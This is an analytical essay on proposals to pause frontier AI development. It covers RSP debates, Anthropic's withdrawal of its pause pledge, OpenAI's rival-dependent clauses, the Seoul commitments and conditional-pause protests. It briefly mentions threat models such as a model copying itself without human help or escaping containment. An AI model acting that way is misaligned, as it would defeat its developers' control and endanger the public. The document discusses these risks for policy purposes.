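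He doubted that campaigning would produce anything like this. He feared a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs that let companies keep accumulating chips and improving algorithms. Progress would then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He still thought, with very low confidence, that an American law against training runs beyond the existing frontier would probably be good, even if enforcement was weak at first. He thought it would be a bad idea to issue an executive order that the next president would probably overturn.

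Karnofsky supported RSPs as a compromise with people who did not share his fears. He thought the most valuable step was agreeing "that a pause needs to be prepared for at all", because people could revise the conditions later. So he was openly using preparation to bring a pause closer, though he also thought preparation was worthwhile for people who did not yet want a pause.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind RSPs, held a similar view. He wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He thought a lasting global pause that also covered hardware would reduce risk more than good RSPs could. But it would have major drawbacks and seemed unlikely without clearer evidence of danger, and he did not want it to be the only option.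 He thought the risk at the time was low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to any increase in risk.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano argued that even a preliminary RSP made a pause more likely, because it obliged the developer to stop if its protections fell behind. He guessed that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold, a figure one reader called wild. He expected RSPs to make effective regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made it harder.

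Karnofsky and Christiano both thought an immediate global pause would be best but campaigned for conditional pauses instead. We can therefore infer little about someone's view of an immediate pause from their support for a conditional one. They may oppose stopping now, or they may want to stop now but be unable to get it.

### The charge that RSPs worked against a pause

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe thought this gap between what people believed and what they campaigned for was doing serious damage. In their 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, they wrote that many people in AI safety privately believed all progress towards human-level AI should stop, but were much louder in their support for responsible scaling policies (RSPs). They argued that politicians and investors therefore concluded that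 hardly anyone wanted a stop and that there was an acceptable way to continue. They said companies then used that impression against the people who did call for a stop.

On a podcast in October 2023, Amodei explained Anthropic's RSP by placing it between two extremes. One was to build and release AI as fast as possible. The other, according to a commenter's transcript under Hubinger's post, was to stop indefinitely or for a specified period. He called this an "extreme position" that made little sense to him, although he had some sympathy for the fears behind it. This put a six-month pause in training the largest models at one end of the range, when it could as easily have been in the middle, since some people wanted to stop for decades.

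Leahy and Gabe called the silence about stopping AI development a lie, and most replies were about the word "lie". One commenter compared it to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it has a better chance, and argued that this is dishonest only if the person also hides their preference for $20. Another suspected that many of the accused did not believe that everything should stop, and worried that people would start treating honest disagreement as dishonesty. A contributor to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* accepted that people who hide their full beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but thought the talk of lying and cowardice was misplaced. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, one of the original pair was disappointed by readers who denied that lies of omission were lies.

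The comparison with the minimum wage seems right, so the criticism doesn't apply to anyone who states both preferences. The post had singled out Christiano for "the loudest silence", but a commenter soon pointed to his newly published account of the pause he would ideally want. Karnofsky gave his view partly so that nobody would mistake his lack of campaigning for opposition. METR revised its page on 26 October, after readers worried that the page presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause that governments could enforce worldwide. The criticism had at least made some people state their views more clearly.

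The other half of the complaint is that a politician could still have chosen the milder option and considered the matter settled, even if every supporter of RSPs had said publicly that they would prefer to stop. This would be the reverse of Volokh's slippery slope, because taking the first step would remove the demand for the next one. Karnofsky answered that this would do little harm. If the public wanted much stricter rules than the companies did, he expected politicians to treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If it did not, he thought conditional pauses would be much better than nothing.

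His answer is persuasive if a moratorium had no chance, and the companies' response to the March letter suggests that it had none. His answer is weaker if a louder and more united campaign could have made one possible, as Leahy and Gabe believed. They based this on what people had told them in meetings, and nobody has measured how much support RSPs drew away from a moratorium.

### The accusation turns round

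In 2023, critics who wanted a stop complained that preparing for a conditional one displaced the campaign for an actual stop. By 2026, people who opposed a stop were making the opposite complaint, that preparation concealed a campaign for one. *A Faction of AI Leaders* treated the employees' July letter this way.

Both sets of critics suspected that advocates of preparation privately wanted to stop, but they disagreed about what the preparation would do. Leahy and Gabe thought it would make a pause less likely by giving companies a respectable way to continue, while the later opponents feared it would make one more likely. Each view depends on what would have happened otherwise. Someone who believes a moratorium is within reach will see a conditional promise as a retreat from it, but the promise is a step towards a pause if the alternative is no restraint at all.

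The suspicion has some basis, since Karnofsky's and Christiano's posts show that some people did privately want to stop. But what people wanted is a poor guide to what they supported. Christiano would have preferred to stop, yet he campaigned for a conditional policy. Perilli signed the moratorium letter despite not wanting any company to stop.

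## Anthropic's pledge to pause, and its withdrawal

For more than two years, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy (RSP) committed the company to "pause the scaling" of its models, delay their release, or both, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to meet its own safety rules (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic withdrew this commitment in February 2026, before any model had triggered a pause.

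### What would have stopped, and when

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or completed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could survive and copy itself without human help.

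Each level had two sets of safeguards. Containment measures, which were mostly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as automated detection of misuse, had to be ready before anyone used it, including Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic promised to test for the next level every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power developers would have needed to reach the same ability without better methods. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from becoming dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could grow fourfold before the next test, which left room for it to grow by another factor of 1.5 if training continued while staff finished testing.

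Suppose that Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2, and a scheduled test shows that the model gives worrying help with a biological weapon. If the ASL-3 containment measures are ready, Anthropic activates them and training continues. If they are not, Anthropic pauses training and studies how dangerous the model is. What it does next depends on the result:

- If the test was too cautious, Anthropic writes a better one, amends the policy and resumes training.
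- If the model is close to ASL-3, training stays paused until the containment measures are in place.
- If the model has already passed ASL-3, Anthropic immediately locks down its weights, and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them.

Customers could keep using the existing models during a pause. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, and to test its procedures for pausing. The policy therefore combined preparation with a conditional commitment. It did not recommend a pause in 2023, because Anthropic thought Claude 2 and probably its rivals' models were still at ASL-2.

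Anthropic's policy gave it two ways out of the pledge. In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might substantially loosen the rules after consulting governments. It could also amend the policy at any time with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to ensure that the company serves the public interest.

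### Revisions that kept the promise

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it replaced the fixed tests and the sixfold margin with a written case that a model was far enough below the danger threshold. If staff couldn't make that case, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This made the policy stricter in one respect, by putting the burden of proof on the company. It also left the trigger to the judgement of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy.

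Anthropic then made two smaller revisions in 2025. In March, it added new thresholds but dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that misuse of weapons knowledge was more likely to come from many users getting around a model's safeguards than from a stolen copy of the model.

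Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its models was low. The safeguards were affordable and mostly ready, so it didn't have to pause.

The example above would have gone differently under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the two executives could approve a quicker substitute that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. Anthropic expected to need these stronger steps rarely.

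### What version 3.0 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did. In the new version, it separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote that it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

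Most of the demanding standards for future models are now in the industry recommendations. For example, Anthropic thinks that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that even a leading state could not steal the model and cause a catastrophe with it. For that stage, Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development and systematic tests of how its models behave, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough. It still promises to maintain the existing ASL-3 protections.

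The industry recommendations set no date for stopping, so they do not call for a pause now. But a developer that could not make the required argument would presumably have to wait until it could. Anthropic was therefore recommending a conditional pause to the whole industry, though it no longer promised to pause alone.

Anthropic partly replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but says they are not hard commitments. In Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify continuing.

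Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
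- **Its competitors are all careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic makes no promise to delay if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation it most wanted to prepare for. The first promise may rarely apply, because the leading companies are usually close together. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation has arisen.

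Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The headline is fair but incomplete. Anthropic eased its promises about future models rather than the protections on existing ones, and it argued that slowing down while others did not could make the world less safe. Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, goes too far. Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause but had not ruled out pausing, and it has since voluntarily delayed a training run. The common summary that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead leaves out the second situation.

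### Changes since February

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. By version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the wording was that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it had not promised to. The addition counters the reading that version 3.0 ruled out other pauses, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything. A second April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the reviewers chosen.

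Anthropic also changed the definition of "highly capable", on which both remaining promises to delay depend. Under the July version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress is twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. It is not met if AI research tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes.

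METR's estimate that the pace at Anthropic had doubled seems close to this second test, but it covered only well-specified tasks and used the company's pace a year earlier as the baseline, rather than its fastest progress before AI could help. People could easily disagree about whether the threshold has been met, and Anthropic would decide.

### The old and new promises compared

The table compares the 2023 pledge with the promises that replaced it, using the five parts of a usable pause.

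| | 2023 pledge | Promises in version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Tests show a model nearing the next level, and the safeguards are not ready | Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and either has a clear lead or has careful competitors |
| **Scope** | Training or deployment of the new model; existing models stay available | Development and deployment "as needed" |
| **Verification** | Anthropic publishes test results where possible | Public Risk Reports, outside review in some cases, and a roughly annual outside check on procedure |
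| **Who decides** | Anthropic | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust must also approve a decision to proceed that rests largely on rivals' risks |
| **Rule for lifting** | The safeguards for the next level are in place | The argument for safety is strong enough, precautions match competitors', or the lead has gone |

The 2023 pledge had a clearer trigger and scope, and a better rule for lifting the pause. Under it, a company that stopped because its security was inadequate could resume only when the security improved. Under the first of the new promises, Anthropic could resume because a competitor had caught up, even if its own model was no safer.

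The new policy is better on verification than the old one. Outsiders learn more about the risks and Anthropic's reasons for going ahead, and if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, it has to say so publicly. It must obtain a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and has important parts blacked out, or if the Trust asks for one. Neither version lets an outsider order Anthropic to stop.

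### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were much less clear than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies could finish. Second, governments had done little and were paying more attention to growth and competition. Third, the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, an American research organisation, had judged its highest standard of protection for model weights to be "currently not possible".

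Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later levels so loosely that it could easily comply. It said this would have undermined the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky (2026) gave a fuller account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the policy's rewrite, but stressed that the views were his own. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect.

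He did not think Anthropic should stop alone in those circumstances. He expected that, without convincing evidence of danger, other people would think the company was raising a false alarm, while its rivals would carry on and perhaps find it easier to raise money and hire staff. He thought a unilateral pause might be right in some future situation but had very little confidence that anyone could specify that situation in advance.

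Karnofsky also thought the pledge was distorting Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could be extremely damaging to the company, so he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He did not believe that staff had made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious problem for any company that tests its own models and would have to stop if they failed. Removing the penalty for failing makes an honest answer easier, and giving the decision to an outsider would also help. Anthropic has removed most of the penalty, but outside reviewers can so far only comment.

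Karnofsky credited the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which had required cooperation from many busy teams. He thought this goal had worked because it was ambitious but achievable, and he designed the Roadmap to set more goals of that kind. He admitted that it is an open question whether the Roadmap can motivate staff as strongly without the threat of a pause.

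### Can a company commit to something it can revise?

The sharpest criticism came in comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. LessWrong is a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter argued that the most important condition for a pause had always been whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea, because they could change the policy if they did not. "That's not how commitments work," the commenter wrote. On this view, Anthropic should have told readers that the RSP was an internal document, published for transparency, that promised nothing about the future.

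Anthropic had described it very differently. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission to the British government, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy and said that Anthropic was adopting the policy unilaterally. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, also describes the original as a commitment to pause. The LessWrong commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

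Karnofsky accepted that readers could easily get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The first claim is plainly true, but the second fits the 2023 text poorly. The emergency clause there concerned a reckless actor close to causing a catastrophe, a much narrower case than rivals declining to make the same promise. Anthropic had also said it expected most revisions to be incremental.

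Some people had expected the pledge to fail. Before the withdrawal, a comment on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* said that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to pause to wait for adequate safeguards. After the withdrawal, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, said he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so before the withdrawal.

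Other commenters said that people had relied on the promise, even when choosing careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what and who had acted on it. He also disputed that Anthropic could revise the policy whenever it liked, saying that the change had taken a year from when he started pushing for it in February 2025.

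That year is evidence that the pledge affected what Anthropic did. Even a promise that nobody else can enforce can constrain the person who made it if breaking it has serious drawbacks. Here the drawbacks included a long internal effort and some loss of trust. They were enough to make Anthropic build safeguards it could manage, but not to make it accept a long stop that its leaders thought would do more harm than good.

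However, the critics are right about the most important case. A promise to pause matters mainly when the company would rather continue, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because that situation was approaching. Karnofsky wants people to judge revisions on their merits, without a strong presumption against loosening a policy. He would keep some obstacles to revision, but a promise does little to bind a company that can drop it whenever that seems best.

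Withdrawing the pledge early was still better than keeping it until a model crossed the threshold and then abandoning it. Governments and rival companies now know not to count on Anthropic to stop alone. Karnofsky considered keeping the old text and using an escape clause later, but he feared this would teach other developers that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

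As the LessWrong commenter pointed out, if Anthropic meant to keep its commitment only while other developers made similar ones, it could have written that condition into the policy in 2023.

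## Promises to stop that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI tied a promise to its rivals' conduct in its 2018 Charter, five years before Anthropic published its pledge. OpenAI worried that the late stages of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

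A careful rival could lead OpenAI to stop. In April 2025, however, the company gave itself permission to loosen its safeguards if a rival builds a dangerous model without comparable ones.

### Stepping aside for a careful rival

OpenAI planned to settle the details of the Charter promise case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Someone would have to forecast the rival's progress and decide whether the rival was careful enough. The Charter names no outsider to do either, and a company that considers itself the safest has a reason to find that no rival qualifies.

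AI development would not pause even if OpenAI fully kept this promise. OpenAI's own project would end, but its help might let the other project finish sooner. Without OpenAI close behind, that project could take more care. People who fear a hurried AGI would welcome that, but the promise offers very little to people who think nobody should build AGI yet.

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on shareholders' returns. The new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 omit the clause. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called this a "180-degree shift", and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Euronews also quoted a blog post from the same month in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared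 AGI to a ring of power that nobody should have. On that view, uniting behind a single winner would be a mistake, however careful the winner was.

The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had stopped repeating the promise without clearly withdrawing it.

### Loosening safeguards because a rival has none

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's frontier safety policy, sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI may not release it without adequate safeguards. OpenAI has pledged to pause at the Critical level, where a model creates new routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well.

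The adjustment clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

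The argument for such a clause is strongest when the risk is deliberate misuse. Suppose ten people want an AI model's help with a cyberattack, and OpenAI's safeguards would stop nine of them. If a rival then offers an equally capable model with no safeguards, all ten can use that model instead, and OpenAI's safeguards stop almost nobody. The safeguards still inconvenience legitimate customers, some of whom may move to the less careful company.

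The argument is much weaker for accidents. A rival's failure to contain its model does not make OpenAI's model less likely to escape, and two poorly contained models are more dangerous than one. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI distinguishes safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a model that causes harm on its own, but the adjustment clause covers both. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent OpenAI from loosening its safeguards against accidents. OpenAI's leadership would decide whether the condition rules out a change, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight from a board committee.

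Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the framework's critics. One concern is that small adjustments can add up. Each could leave the overall risk almost unchanged, yet after several the company would be much less careful than when it started. If other developers adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company in the industry.

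OpenAI partly guards against this by measuring danger from a fixed baseline. It tracks a capability only if it enables harm that people could not already cause with existing tools, and it gives the tools available in 2021 as an example. If the baseline moved with the market, each reckless release would make the next model look less dangerous. OpenAI says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which capabilities to track. But the baseline does move when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient, because its safety group also considers the risk from other companies' models. OpenAI's framework does not repeat the three conditions for this decision, so rivals' conduct could influence an ordinary release without any public acknowledgement.

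The clause could also affect a pause, because it covers models at the Critical level. A rival's recklessness could in principle lower the standard that OpenAI has to meet before ending a halt. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became that capable, but it was still rewriting the document in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. The clause therefore seems to have still been in place when OpenAI first had a model at that level.

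A rival's conduct cannot excuse a company from the law the way it can from a voluntary promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says there that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. The company can loosen those extra practices more easily than the ones the law requires.

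### The Seoul promise

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. This central condition does not mention rivals. The companies were to define the thresholds in consultation with governments and others before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the commitment to halt dangerous models.

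AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. DeepSeek was not one of the original sixteen. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

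On paper, the Seoul promise is stronger than most of those that followed. It covers development as well as release, and a company cannot escape it by pointing to a reckless competitor. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with it, since both of the company's remaining promises to delay depend on where its competitors stand. OpenAI's adjustment clause also does not fit it well, because the Seoul promise concerns the risk from a company's own model, while the clause concerns how much that model adds to dangers that others have already created.

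It would still be difficult to show that either company had broken its word. The commitments are voluntary, and *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* quotes the passage under which each company demonstrates compliance by publishing a safety framework. A company that writes its own framework has a lot of influence over where the thresholds are set, and can move them when a model comes close. Under the Seoul text, a company can't use the excuse that its rivals are worse, but it still judges its own risks.

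### Two hunger strikes, two demands

In September 2025, two protesters went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices. Guido Reichstadter, who founded a campaign to ban superintelligence permanently, sat outside Anthropic in San Francisco. His letter to Dario Amodei demanded an immediate halt to frontier AI development, according to Particle.news' *Hunger Strikes at Anthropic and DeepMind Push for Coordinated Pause*. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, joined the strike outside Google DeepMind's office in London. He asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, only to say publicly that the company would stop if the other leading companies did too.

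Trazzi was almost as worried as Reichstadter. In an essay for Business Insider (2025), he wrote that he was terrified of an AI far better than any human at engineering viruses and other weapons, and thought one would more likely than not exist before 2030. He hoped that real restraint would become possible if the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all made the same commitment, so he was not asking one laboratory to halt alone. The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development Outside Google DeepMind* reported that he thought public statements by enough leaders would produce global coordination around a pause.

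A conditional demand for a pause is harder to dismiss than an unconditional one. An executive can dismiss Reichstadter's demand by saying that a rival would take the lead, but that answer doesn't work against Trazzi's, which applies only if the rivals stop too. An executive who still refuses has to explain why even a joint pause would be wrong, or admit to wanting to continue whatever anyone else does. Trazzi also considered his request reasonable given Hassabis's previous public statements.

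Some people in the AI safety community disagreed with the strike. One critic thought there was almost no chance that all the major companies would agree to stop unless the American government told them to, so a statement from Hassabis would be useful only as a sign of his views. The critic suggested asking him to call on the government to stop everyone, perhaps on condition that China did the same. This is a much bigger request, but it seems better if the aim is a pause that governments enforce, because an executive can start lobbying for one without waiting for a rival.

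Neither company responded immediately. Trazzi later said in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, a post introducing his documentary, that some DeepMind employees had supported the protest internally.

### What Hassabis agreed to

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis gave something like the answer Trazzi wanted. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to catch up, if every other big AI company in the world were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so." *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

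He then described an old hope that, as AGI approached, the best researchers would complete the final steps together in an international body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use" unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and he thought international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

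Hassabis was giving an opinion rather than making a promise. Chang asked what he would advocate, and Hassabis did not say that DeepMind would stop. He also left the timing unclear. A plain yes to Chang's question would favour an immediate joint pause, but he talked mostly about the last steps before AGI and may have meant a pause that begins when those steps are close.

By July Hassabis had a more definite proposal. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that he wanted an American standards body to see new models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, the frontier laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. The plan includes a trigger and an outside examiner, and his answer at Davos had neither. But an American body could not by itself meet the condition he had set in January, that the whole world take part.

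### The marches of 2026

After Hassabis's answer, Stop The AI Race (2026), a group that Trazzi speaks for, announced a march in San Francisco on 21 March, saying that "Demis has taken the first step" and that Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei should follow. Its plan included independent auditors to check compliance. Campbell (2026) reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* that dozens of people gathered outside Anthropic and then went to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi told her he thought "we can enforce" the conditional pause once everyone had agreed to it.

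In June, on the page for a second march, Stop The AI Race again asked Altman, Amodei and Hassabis for a public answer. Hassabis had already replied at Davos, but evidently not to the group's satisfaction. The group noted that Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race. It also claimed that OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing if another laboratory is closer to AGI. That omits most of the condition, since the other laboratory must also be safety-conscious and close to success, and that laboratory would keep working.

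A march on 11 July asked the chief executive of every major AI laboratory to commit to pausing frontier development if every other major laboratory "credibly does the same". This modest demand attracted people who might have avoided a broader protest. The writer Robin Sloan, who joined the march, said in his blog post *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but admired the elegance of this demand.

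Small differences in wording would matter a lot if anyone made the promise. In his Business Insider essay, Trazzi asked DeepMind not to *release* another frontier model, which would still allow it to train one. His open letter, quoted by Dazed, asked it to halt *development* and extended the condition to companies in the West and China.

The condition also varied. The essay asked DeepMind to hold back if the other companies *agreed* to do the same. Once every company had made that promise, each would have to act on it, because the others' agreement would satisfy its condition. The July marchers asked each company to pause if the others *did* the same. Every company could make that promise and keep training without breaking it, because none would have stopped first. The companies would still need to agree on a date and on someone to confirm that they had all stopped. The auditors the organisers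 proposed could confirm this.

### Why an executive might refuse

An executive who thinks a joint pause would be harmful has a reason to refuse to join one. In November 2026, Amodei described pausing as undesirable. That is hard to reconcile with an open-ended promise to join a pause, regardless of what his company wrote in June about following its rivals.

Other executives may support some limit on AI without wanting to tie it to what competitors do. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed shared safety standards, but also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman added on X that the limits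 on superintelligence could rise as safety measures improved. These statements describe an outcome OpenAI would refuse to accept, but the marchers cannot learn from them whether OpenAI would stop next month if everyone else did.

A company that abandons a promise can also draw protests. Stop The AI Race cited Anthropic's abandoned pledge as a reason to march on its offices. Executives who expect to change their minds may therefore find it safer to promise nothing.

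### The cost of promising when nobody expects to pay

Wright pointed out that Hassabis's answer was "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to be willing soon. Such a promise is easier to make when it depends on more companies, because it is less likely to take effect. As an illustration, suppose each rival had an 80% chance of joining a pause, independently of the others. A promise that depends on one rival, as in Amodei's remark about himself and Hassabis, would take effect 80% of the time. That would fall to 41% with four rivals and 13% with nine. In reality, the companies' decisions would influence one another, and some companies may have almost no chance of joining.

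A promise to stop if rivals do tells us little about the person making it when rivals are very unlikely to stop. An executive who privately opposes any pause might gain goodwill worth 2 by promising to join one, and lose 50 if her rivals stopped and she had to follow. Promising benefits her as long as she thinks the chance of that is below 4%. A colleague who sincerely wants a joint pause would make the same promise, and the public could not tell them apart. If the chance rose to 10%, the insincere executive's expected loss would be 5, more than the goodwill is worth, so she would do better to refuse.

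Making such a promise therefore becomes riskier as other companies sign up, and the first executive to promise risks very little. If four of five companies have already agreed to pause on condition that all the others do, the fifth is in effect deciding whether all five will stop. Hassabis answered before any of his main rivals had made such a promise, so his "I think so" is weak evidence of what he would do if he were the last to decide.

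Trazzi's strategy makes some sense. Early promises are easy to obtain because executives give up little by making them, and each promise makes the next refusal more conspicuous. A shocking incident could also suddenly make the condition much more likely to be met, and executives who had promised when it seemed remote would then have to pause or publicly break their promise. Anthropic's experience suggests that some would break it, or withdraw it as soon as they saw that they might have to pause.

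Promises that are easy to make can also do harm. A chief executive who says he would stop if the others did can sound cautious while racing as fast as anyone, and can blame whichever company is least likely to agree. One company that refuses to stop releases all the others from such a promise. If that company is also careless about safety, OpenAI's adjustment clause might allow OpenAI to relax its own safeguards as well.

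An executive who wants people to believe the promise can take on some of its burdens now, without waiting for a rival to agree. He could admit auditors, agree on what they would check in a pause, or lobby for a law that would bind his own company along with the rest.

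## Plans for a halt from people who want one used

Some of the most detailed plans for stopping AI development come from people who want governments to use them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, has drafted a treaty for a worldwide halt. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has worked out how the United States and China might slow down together. Both groups openly want this to happen, which raises the question of how much of their preparation would be useful to someone who doesn't.

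### The off switch and the halt

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of MIRI distinguish an Off Switch, the ability to stop dangerous AI activities, from a Halt, a long moratorium that uses that ability. They want both because they think a Halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction. Many of their research questions would also interest someone who wanted only the Off Switch, including what features it needs, how governments can monitor the computing power they know about, and how companies and officials should respond to an AI emergency.

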